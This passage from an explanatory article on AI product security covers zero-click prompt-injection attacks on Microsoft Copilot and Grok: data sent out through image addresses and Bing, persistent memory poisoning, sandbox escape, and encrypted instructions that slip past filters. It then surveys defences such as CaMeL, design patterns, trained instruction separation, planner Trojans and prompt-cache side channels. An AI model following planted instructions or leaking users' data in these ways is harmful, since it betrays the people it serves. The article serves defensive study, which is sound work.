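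Later that month, Varonis published CoSnitch. Microsoft lists the affected product as Copilot Web, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, though many reports just say "Copilot". According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers kept asking Copilot why it had refused their requests and used its explanations to plan the next attempt. They eventually built a link that ran a hostile prompt as soon as someone clicked it.

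The prompt could take data the victim had shared with Copilot, as well as data from Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them. Varonis also found that a malicious web page could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize it. Changing the password, the usual response to a stolen account, would not have removed these instructions.

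### ReLeak's three exits

On December 3, the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel one year later. In each attack, the attacker sends an email that the employee never opens, and an ordinary request causes Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot can then read anything the employee is allowed to read. The attacks differ in how they get the data out.

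The first used an image address, much like the postcode example. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that when the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it from the attacker's server and sent the attacker the data in the address. The employee's browser had to contact only Microsoft, so a company watching for connections to unfamiliar servers could easily have missed the theft.

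In the second, the planted text made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in it. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and requested the link. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. An employee who noticed something odd could not have stopped the leak by closing the chat.

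In the third attack, code running in Copilot's sandbox sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft promises in its documentation that such sandboxes have no network traffic in or out. Other products for building custom Copilot agents offer the same code tool, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

The Cato researchers found these weaknesses with AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt under human direction.

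| Attack | What the user does | Data in reach | Way out | Safeguard that failed | Microsoft's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Anything in Copilot's context | Web address containing the data | Guardrails against planted instructions | In place by June 11, 2025; details not public |
| SearchLeak | Clicks a link to a Microsoft domain | Emails, calendar, files, login codes | Bing | Link filters, handling of the displayed answer | Early June 2026; details not public |
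| ChatMate | Asks about a malicious document | The victim's Microsoft 365 data | Live connection after escape from the sandbox | Check on code, sandbox isolation | Not established |
| CoSnitch | Clicks a link | Data shared with Copilot, connected email, files and calendar | Transfer to the attacker's server | Guardrails against hostile prompts | August 2026; details not public |
| ReLeak, images | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Anything the user may read | Image address fetched by Bing | Injection protection | November 15, 2026, on Microsoft's servers |
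| ReLeak, files | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Anything the user may read | Link in a saved document | Injection protection | November 11, 2026, on Microsoft's servers |
| ReLeak, code | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Anything the user may read | Network connection from the sandbox | Injection protection, sandbox isolation | September 17, 2026, on Microsoft's servers |

*Seven attack chains on Microsoft's Copilot products. CoSnitch affected Copilot Web, and the others affected Microsoft 365 Copilot.*

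Microsoft reveals very little about its repairs. Its SearchLeak advisory states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw and that users need to do nothing. Microsoft had given the same title to an advisory on another Copilot flaw a month earlier, and to its EchoLeak advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. TechRadar could only speculate that the CoSnitch repair stopped Copilot from explaining its guardrails. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to work around a repair, but customers then learn how much a repair fixed mainly from the next successful attack.

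### Encrypted instructions in Grok

Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, has a similar problem to Microsoft's. In August 2026, Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa showed how an attacker could steal a user's data from it. The attacker encrypts hostile instructions and puts them on a web page together with the key. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, explains that when a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the instructions and follows them. It assembles what the instructions describe as a further "decryption key", which is actually the user's personal data, and sends it to a web address that the attacker controls.

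The researchers believe the input filter missed the attack because it scanned the page as fixed text and did not decrypt anything. The instructions became readable only after they had passed the check. ChatMate exploited a similar gap, since Copilot's safety check scanned disguised code before it was unpacked. Better lists of suspicious phrases would have done little against either attack.

Adversa reported the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica published its report in August. People who used Grok in that period were exposed to a known, unfixed flaw, which left them worse off than Copilot's users were when SearchLeak became public. SC Media also reports that the method got past safety rules in Google's Gemini, though that is less serious than taking a user's data.

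### No confirmed thefts

All these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and no finder or vendor has reported a real victim. Microsoft's advisories list EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited, and Varonis also found no evidence of abuse of CoSnitch. Antipov reports that Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, and of no real attacks, on the day of publication.

News coverage sometimes blurs these statements. For EchoLeak, SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft had found no evidence of exploitation, while Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the company's stronger claim that attackers did not reach sensitive data. Faisal's opening summary attributes the assurance that ReLeak affected no customers to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it to Cato, which cannot see all of Microsoft's records. Coverage can also exaggerate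 the threat. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although the attacks were built by researchers who had reported them to Microsoft.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody exploited these flaws than it would be for an ordinary break-in. An attacker who uses a stolen password often leaves a record of an unusual login, but here the assistant used the employee's own permissions, and in two of the ReLeak attacks Microsoft's servers sent the data out. A customer would have had trouble finding the theft even if it had suspected one. Microsoft can search more easily, but its advisories give one-word answers that don't describe how it searched or how far back its logs went. Widespread abuse would probably have been discovered, so it is reasonable to conclude that there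 was none, but a few careful thefts from chosen targets are much harder to rule out.

Microsoft's advisories confirm that the SearchLeak and CoSnitch flaws were real and required an action by the user, as Varonis had reported. The CoSnitch advisory credits three people, including a Microsoft employee, which suggests that Varonis may not have been the only one to find the flaw. ReLeak has less independent support so far. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same patch dates as the other reports but labels its story as based on a single source. Two of the three flaws had only reserved entries in the public catalogue when the news appeared. The third had a published CVSS score of 8.6, which Antipov reports was raised from 7.4.

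### Do the repairs reach the cause?

Cato argues that they do not. Its researchers complain that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and that Copilot still could not reliably separate outside content from legitimate instructions. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it.

Varonis's SearchLeak attack used Bing to carry data out, and Microsoft repaired that flaw in early June 2026. By August 20, Cato had reported its own attack through a similar Bing channel, which Microsoft closed on November 15. Cato's attack was more dangerous because it needed no click. The June repair left at least one other way to carry data out through Bing, and it may have blocked only Varonis's route.

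The sandbox also failed more than once. ChatMate escaped from it, and ReLeak sent data out of it by a method that may or may not have been related. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes another failure in a related Microsoft product, where a malicious skill read commands from the attacker's server and sent back emails, files and chat history. Microsoft's classification also suggests a shared cause, since it labels EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch as command injection. However, that label covers a broad family of flaws, so it cannot prove a shared cause by itself.

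Defenders of Microsoft's process can point out that the company fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and all three ReLeak flaws on its own servers. Customers had nothing to install, so none were left running an old version, which is how attackers exploit many ordinary software flaws. Fixes for SearchLeak and ReLeak were in place before the details became public, and no abuse has come to light. The finders also had to use new features, such as file creation, for some later attacks, which is consistent with some older routes having closed.

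The weakness in this defence is that repairs took weeks or months. The researchers who found EchoLeak waited about five months for a fix, and those who found CoSnitch waited about eight. Cato reported three flaws between July 29 and August 20, so the sandbox flaw stayed open for four to seven weeks after it was reported, and the other two for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Anyone else who found one of these flaws before it was fixed could have exploited it.

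The two readings are compatible, because one is about how quickly Microsoft repairs a known flaw and the other is about whether a similar flaw will appear. The evidence favours Cato on the second question. A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot can treat these attacks as fixed, except for ChatMate, whose repair it should confirm with Microsoft. But it should assume that there are other ways to take data out, and that new features will add more. When it decides which files and mailboxes the assistant may read, it should consider what data a stranger could take by sending an email in the months before Microsoft repairs a flaw.

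Central patching helps the kitchen shop less, because the shop or its plugin company decides whether the chat window loads images. If the window does load them, an attacker could use a hostile review and the postcode trick to send out a customer's address, and the model's provider would not mention it in any advisory.

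## Designing the product so that a hijacked model can do little

No test can show that a model will resist every hostile review, and none can rule out a Trojan. The kitchen shop should therefore assume that the model will eventually request a refund it shouldn't, and design the product so that such a request does little damage. Defences differ in what they guarantee. Limits in the shop's own code hold whatever the model outputs. If the planning model is sound and never receives strangers' text, that text cannot add actions. Filters and special training only make a successful attack less likely.

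### Limits outside the model

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the access its job requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises against giving an agent more rights than its user has, and recommends cutting those rights further where possible. It also suggests replacing general tools with narrow ones. For example, the file-search command "find" can also run code on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a tool that cannot run code.

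In the shop, the refund function matters most. If it accepts any order number and any amount up to $200, a hijacked model can refund a stranger's order or pay $180 for a $38 kettle. The shop can rewrite the function so that its server takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the model, and pays only if:

- the order belongs to this customer, is recent enough and has no earlier refund
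- the amount is no more than the customer paid
- the money goes back to the original card or account
- the day's automatic refunds are still below a fixed total

These checks are useless if the model can bypass them. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent and everything it acts on. The design assumes that the agent may produce wrong plans, and gives only the gateway the credentials and network access needed to carry out plans. The shop's payment key should likewise be stored with the refund function, where the model and its other tools cannot reach it. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that permission controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

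Such limits cap the loss. An attacker who obtained ten refunds through the old function could take $2,000. With the new checks, ten refunds on $38 kettles come to $380, and the attacker must first have bought ten kettles. But the checks don't verify that a claim is true, so a customer whose kettle arrived intact can still pass all of them by saying it was damaged.

Limits on outbound traffic reduce the data a hijacked model can leak. The shop can display replies as plain text, load images only from its own server, and make only links to its own pages clickable. It should also restrict any service that fetches web addresses on its behalf, since the ReLeak attacks on Copilot got data out through Microsoft's own servers. Data can still leak through a route the shop allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked model can put stolen data in a plausible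 message. The shop should therefore let the assistant email only the address on the customer's account, and have it fill in a fixed template where possible.

### Human approval and its limits

Some actions could do enough damage that a person should approve them first, but approval works badly when people have to give it too often. Suppose the shop pays 400 refunds a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one. That takes three hours and 20 minutes, nearly all of it on legitimate claims, and the employee will soon start approving refunds without reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. Experience offers limited protection against fatigue. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message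 while jet-lagged.

If the shop requires approval only for refunds above $100, and 20 refunds a day exceed that, reviewing them takes ten minutes. An attacker who learns the threshold will ask for $99, so the shop still needs the daily limit on automatic refunds.

Even an attentive reviewer can approve an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant that hides private data in a draft using invisible characters, and a coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious package in the code so that the developer will install it when the program fails to build. In the shop, the model could give the employee a false explanation. If it writes "photo shows a crack along the base" and the employee sees only that sentence, the employee is relying on the model's claim. Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the order record and show the customer's own words and photo.

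Requiring approval also does not prevent harm that occurs before an employee reviews the request. If the model has already leaked an address by loading an image, rejecting a refund does not undo the leak.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, without reading it.

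Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea and repairs a flaw in it. Willison explains the system with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the address extracted and sends the reminder.
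2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that this address came from an email, which a stranger could have written. CaMeL calls such labels capabilities. They state where a value came from and who may read it.
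5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the recipient is not a trusted address, it blocks the message or asks the user.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, that instruction has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The last two steps are meant to catch this substitution, which was the flaw in the two-model design.

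CaMeL's fixed program protects the choice of actions even without policies. Protecting the values used in those actions requires policies, which someone has to write and maintain, and a missing rule leaves a gap. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. This suits an employee's own assistant but is a poor fit for the kitchen shop, where the user is a customer who may be the attacker.

### CaMeL's results and what it costs

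CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers counted two successful injections in their own evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent only quoted a hostile hotel review, but the benchmark's automatic check scored this as a successful attack. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded in an adapted rerun of the full benchmark.

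The same rerun completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent, but the results of later tests, including the study of false facts by Zhang and colleagues, mostly contradict this.

Much of this cost comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models:

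| CaMeL setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policies off | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 |
| Policies on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 |

*Results from the reruns by Garby and colleagues. With so few tasks, the completion rates have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points.*

Against these attacks, the policies prevented few successes and roughly halved the number of completed tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan, so the fixed program was enough. The policies are still needed when the plan already contains a call the attacker could misuse, as it did in the other 47 combinations. A refund assistant handling a complaint is always in this position, because its plan legitimately includes a refund.

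The fixed program can also make tasks fail, because the planning model has to choose its steps before it sees any data and can't add one when a result requires it. The model needs to know the format of every tool's output in advance, too. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks without any policies. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which seem to anticipate more of what can happen when they plan.

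CaMeL also costs more to run than an unprotected agent. In tests with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task.

### Gaps in CaMeL and later repairs

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to record that a value depends on a secret. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that clears the flag never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as depending on the secret balance. If the program then sends an email only when the flag is still set, the email reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that the interpreter doesn't track. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.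 A planning model would rarely write such programs by accident, so these leaks matter most if the model is compromised.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative agent, Randori, on an interpreter with computer-checked security proofs. Randori tests and corrects its program on made-up data before running it on real data, so hostile text cannot influence the corrections. The program can also explicitly approve the use of particular untrusted values, which allows some tasks that strict policies would forbid. With its checks on, Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successful attacks used versions of the altered payment document, which no source-tracking system can block while still letting the agent follow the document. The comparison with CaMeL somewhat favours Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

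Another improvement is to check the program before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules. One rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path to the planning model, which can try to repair the program. The method sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies loops.

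Products made of several agents create a new problem because one agent can pass a planted instruction to another that trusts it. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A second agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator never read the planted text, but its program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated requests from the coordinator as trusted, so it followed the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

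Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and stops tool results from entering the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with the repair. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all of the benchmark's fixed attacks without any of these defences, so the zero is weaker evidence for the repair than the explanation of how it keeps tool results out of the instructions.

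Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect, because a click does different things in different places. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for everything it expected to appear. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But without adding any new action to the program, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent down a branch meant for real cookie notices and on to the attacker's website. *Twin Agent* (2026) loosens the separation differently, by letting an agent that explores untrusted material pass short, restricted hints to the agent that acts.

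### Simpler patterns for narrower products

Most products do not need a planner that can handle any request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to be reliably safe with current models, but that an agent built for one application can be. They say that once a model has read untrusted text, the design must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

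| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A hostile request can get the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the details of a planned call, such as an amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer | Distort the answer for its own document |
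| Dual LLM | One model plans and another, without tools, reads | Return false values |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Return false values, unless a policy stops their use |
| Context minimisation | The product deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | A hostile message can distort the first step |

*The six patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.*

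One of their examples is a furniture shop's support assistant that files returns. They recommend an action selector or context minimisation for it, but they assume that its search never retrieves product reviews, which the kitchen shop's assistant does retrieve. For reviews, they suggest map-reduce, in which a separate model reads each review and may return only fixed labels, such as "good price" or "easy to use", which ordinary code then counts. A hostile review can still give its own product every good label, as any dishonest five-star review can. They also advise combining patterns, so the kitchen shop could use an action selector for orders and map-reduce for reviews.

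Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers changes that send no data out of the product, such as a wrongful refund.

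The kitchen shop's assistant has all three properties. Removing reviews from its context would not change that, because customers' messages are also untrustworthy input. Taken literally, the rule would require supervision of every session that could end in a refund, no matter how strict the server's checks are. The patterns are more useful here because they distinguish an assistant that can pay any amount from one that can only refund $38 to the card that was charged. An agent with only two of the properties can also be unsafe. For example, one that reads reviews and rewrites public product descriptions could publish false claims without seeing any private data.

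Checking agents one at a time can also miss a violation. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team of agents that approves and makes payments. Each agent obeys the rule, but the team as a whole breaks it because text passes between them. Designers can catch this by mapping every path that text can take and looking for an agent that can change something and is reachable by both untrusted text and private data.

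### Filters and trained separation

An input filter looks for hostile instructions before the model reads a text, and an output filter inspects replies and tool calls before they take effect. With either filter, an attacker must deceive both the filter and the model. But most such filters are themselves models that miss some attacks, and adaptive attacks got past most of the published defences that researchers have tested against them. A filter that only checks whether a message concerns kitchen goods is even simpler to defeat, since an attacker can put a real question about a kettle and a hostile request in the same message.

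A filter can score as well as a structural limit on a benchmark without giving the same protection. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that using a model to clean tool results before the agent reads them was about as secure as CaMeL or better on AgentDojo, with less than a fifth of the input tokens. But if the cleaning model doesn't recognise an attack's wording, there is no other defence, whereas CaMeL's fixed program would still not contain the attacker's extra step.

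Some output checks give a narrow guarantee. For example, code can reject any answer that isn't one of three permitted words. This prevents an attacker from including a web address in the output, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is correct.

Training can also teach a model to separate instructions from data. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) tested a recent attempt at this, IBM's LLMON, in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*. LLMON puts every instruction, document and tool result in its own labelled block. Another block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. The labels are special tokens that ordinary text, such as a review, can't reproduce.

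The researchers trained two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples in this format. Many contained competing instructions that the model had to ignore, and 130,000 contained planted attacks. They compared the two models with others trained in the usual way.

| Test | 3 billion, usual training | 3 billion, LLMON | 8 billion, usual training | 8 billion, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
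| Instructions planted in text | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Instructions planted in tool results | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Varied indirect attacks by a security team | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| Hostile request from the user | 82.4% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 67.3% |

*Attack success rates in the experiments by Shbita and colleagues.*

In the third row, 15% to 20% of indirect attacks still worked when a security team varied them, so the problem is further from solved than the first row alone would suggest. The format cannot help much when the user is the attacker, because the hostile text is then in the block the model is supposed to obey. The training had little effect on average ability, which was unchanged in the smaller model and 1.4 points lower in the larger one.

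Measurements inside the smaller model help explain why some attacks still work. A model uses attention to weigh earlier text when it produces the next token. In the layers where LLMON made the most difference, about 87% of the attention given to instructions went to the correct one, compared with 26% to 38% after usual training. The competing instructions received less weight, but nothing blocked them. Shbita and colleagues call the result a learned behaviour rather than an enforced guarantee.

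An integrator that rents a closed model cannot train it this way and depends on the provider's training. The integrator can still put outside text in the role with the least authority and add a filter. Both measures are worth having because they leave fewer attacks to be contained by the limits on what the model can do.

### One refund, designed twice

A customer asks for a refund on a $38 kettle. In the first design, the shop gives one model the complaint, the order, the product page with its reviews, and a tool that can refund any order up to $200. The model reads everything before deciding which order to refund and how much to pay, so a review that imitates a management notice or an invoice that claims $180 in repair costs could influence either decision.

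In the second design, code makes both decisions before any model reads a review:

1. The customer logs in and selects the order. Code takes the order number from that selection and the price, $38, from the order record.
2. A model without tools reads the complaint. The shop wants to know whether other customers report the same fault, so the model also reads the kettle's reviews. It returns a short summary and one of three reasons: "damaged", "late" or "other".
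3. Code rejects any other reason and applies the server's checks. "Damaged" leads to a refund of exactly $38. The other reasons go to an employee.
4. Code sends the customer a standard reply. The summary goes only to staff.

| Attack | The model chooses order and amount | Code chooses order and amount |
|---|---|---|
| A review demands a refund for someone else's order | Can work | Cannot work |
| An invoice raises $38 to $180 | Can work | Cannot work |
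| A review falsely claims that every kettle in the batch is cracked | Wrongful refund of up to $200 | Wrongful refund of $38 |
| A customer lies about a crack | Wrongful refund of up to $200 | Wrongful refund of $38 |
| Hostile text makes a real complaint look baseless | Wrongful refusal | Needless delay, or a refusal if the employee believes the summary |
| Hostile text adds a harmful link to the reply | Can work | Cannot work |

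The main remaining attack is a false summary. Suppose a customer complains only that a kettle is the wrong shade of blue, but an attacker has posted a review claiming that the whole batch arrives cracked. The model may return "damaged" and write that the customer reported a crack. Every check passes because the format, order and price are all correct. The shop can prevent this by keeping reviews out of refund decisions and counting reports of faults separately. Customers could still lie, as they could before the shop had an assistant, but asking for the kettle back before paying the refund would remove most of the profit.

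The second design handles fewer cases automatically, because partial refunds, compensation for late parcels and goodwill gestures all need staff or further code. CaMeL could cover more of these cases with a policy that refund amounts must come from the order record, but for a single, predictable task, a few lines of ordinary code give the same protection without a planner. The server checks introduced at the start of this design process would also improve the first design considerably, and a shop that cannot rebuild its assistant should add those first.

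### If the planning model has a Trojan

Separation protects the planner from text written by strangers, but not from a Trojan already in the planning model. Foerster and colleagues state that their design assumes the attacker cannot modify that model. If the trigger is the word "heron" and a customer's complaint contains it, the planner reads the word as part of the user's request and can write a hostile program. Planning before reading, the two-model design and CaMeL's fixed program do not stop this, because they all carry out whatever the planner decides.

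Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions even if the plan is corrupt. But a policy that checks only where a value came from can miss a Trojan. In CaMeLoT, a value that the planner writes directly into its program counts as trusted. A compromised planner could therefore write the attacker's account number into the program and pass the rule against paying recipients taken from untrusted text. A rule that allows payments only to the card on the order record would stop this, because it doesn't depend on trusting the planner.

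The designs that limit the damage from a Trojan in the planner put hard limits on its actions. Server-side checks cap what any plan can achieve, and an action selector confines the model to a list of allowed actions, though a Trojan could still pick the wrong one. The second refund design has no planning model to compromise, but a Trojan in its reading model could return "damaged" whenever "heron" appears, which would cost $38 per order, up to the daily limit.

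In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as the adversary. Their system translates each proposed action into logic and lets it run only if a separate program finds no conflict with fixed rules. No attack succeeded in their two test scenarios. The security guarantee holds only if the model cannot bypass the checker and the rules cover everything that matters. For example, a rule limiting refunds to the price paid would not stop a compromised model from refunding undamaged goods, one legitimate-looking order at a time, until it reached the daily limit.

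## Checking for leaks between customers and for attacks on availability and cost

A cap on refunds doesn't stop attackers who want information. They can time the answers from the kitchen shop's assistant, watch its encrypted traffic or ask it about its prompt. These methods don't need planted instructions like those used to steal data from Copilot. Other attackers make the answers slow and expensive without making them wrong.

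### What a shared prompt cache reveals

A model has to process its whole context before it produces the first token of an answer. Providers store the intermediate results in a prompt cache. When a later request begins with the same tokens, called the prefix, the provider reuses the stored results for them and computes only the rest, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share a cache, this difference in timing can leak information between them. An attacker can send a text, notice an unusually fast start and conclude that someone else recently sent a text with the same beginning.

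Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers timed the first token of 250 such requests and of 250 requests with entirely new letters. They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two curves:

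*D* = max over *t* of [*F*₁(*t*) − *F*₀(*t*)]

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the share of requests with a repeated beginning that got a first token within time *t*, and *F*₀(*t*) is the same share for requests with new letters. Without a shared cache, the curves differ only by chance. The researchers reported a cache only if chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 million tests.

The timing test detected prompt caching at eight of the 17 providers. It missed DeepSeek's cache, which the researchers confirmed from cached-token counts in the responses. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, but shared the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within each organisation. After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers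 made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the audit was published.

The audit showed that an attacker could confirm a guessed prompt, which is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues could not recover prompts token by token, because that required reliably detecting a single extra cached token. The cache also stored every guess they sent, so a second measurement might only have detected their own earlier guess.

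### How relays bring the leak back

OpenAI and Anthropic now state that different organisations never share caches. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* also says that on Anthropic's own API, each workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) has a separate cache. But many relays send all their customers' requests through their own accounts, so the provider treats each relay's customers as one organisation.

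*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks for cache sharing between accounts in late 2025. None of them shared caches between accounts that called them directly, but all three did when requests went through OpenRouter. Of those routed requests, every test request from a second customer hit the cache at Groq, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter their own provider key.

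Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025. The following summer, Sun, Cai and colleagues (*KeyPooling*, 2026) still found sharing for 12 of the 28 popular closed OpenRouter models they listed. They found none for one model on the route they tested, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. They also tested five open-source relay programs, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and all five leaked when customers shared one.

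Sun and colleagues also got further than Gu and colleagues in reading an unknown text, recovering eight words in the right order on one live relay. To tell the victim's cache entries from their own, they also sent every guess to a second, matching context that the victim had never used. But each word was one of only four known candidates, and the full procedure took 258 requests. With 2,048 candidates per word, it would take 98,370 requests. For now, the realistic danger is that someone confirms a guess, such as whether another company is using a leaked system prompt or has submitted a particular contract.

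A shop that uses a relay can run Sun and colleagues' test with two accounts and four requests:

1. Account A sends a long random text, of at least 1,500 tokens or so, since providers don't cache short prompts.
2. Account B sends the same text.
3. Account A repeats it.
4. Account B sends a different random text.

The response to each request usually includes the number of input tokens read from the cache. If that number is above zero for the second request, the accounts share a cache. It must be above zero for the third, because otherwise caching did not work and the test is inconclusive. It should be zero for the fourth. A clean result applies only to the model and route tested, since a relay may send the next request through another account.

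Only the relay or the provider can repair a shared cache, but the shop can avoid it by supplying its own provider key or buying directly from the provider. A relay can repair the cache by attaching a secret code for each customer to every request. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of input by 1.7% to 2.5% if customers still shared the public instructions at the start of their prompts, and would more than double it if they shared nothing.

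The shop's own customers also share a single provider account. OpenAI lets an integrator set a separate cache key for each customer, which it says helps prevent this kind of probing on recent models. Each customer's first request must then store the system prompt again. For a 3,000-token prompt on GPT-6 Astra, that costs 3.75 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for reading a stored copy.

The kitchen shop can probably avoid this expense. Its customers never see the cached-token counts, and if the login name and order come right after the system prompt, any two customers' contexts match only up to the end of that prompt. The expense is easier to justify for a product in which users submit their own long documents.

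An integrator that runs its own model has to keep its customers separate itself. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), common serving software looks up stored results by their tokens alone, with no record of who sent them. *Mirage* (2026) notes that adding a different value, called a salt, for each user stops one user's request from matching another's stored results, but also loses the speed gained by sharing them.

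### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size or timing of the packets that carry it. Many products stream answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so a longer token makes a larger packet. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

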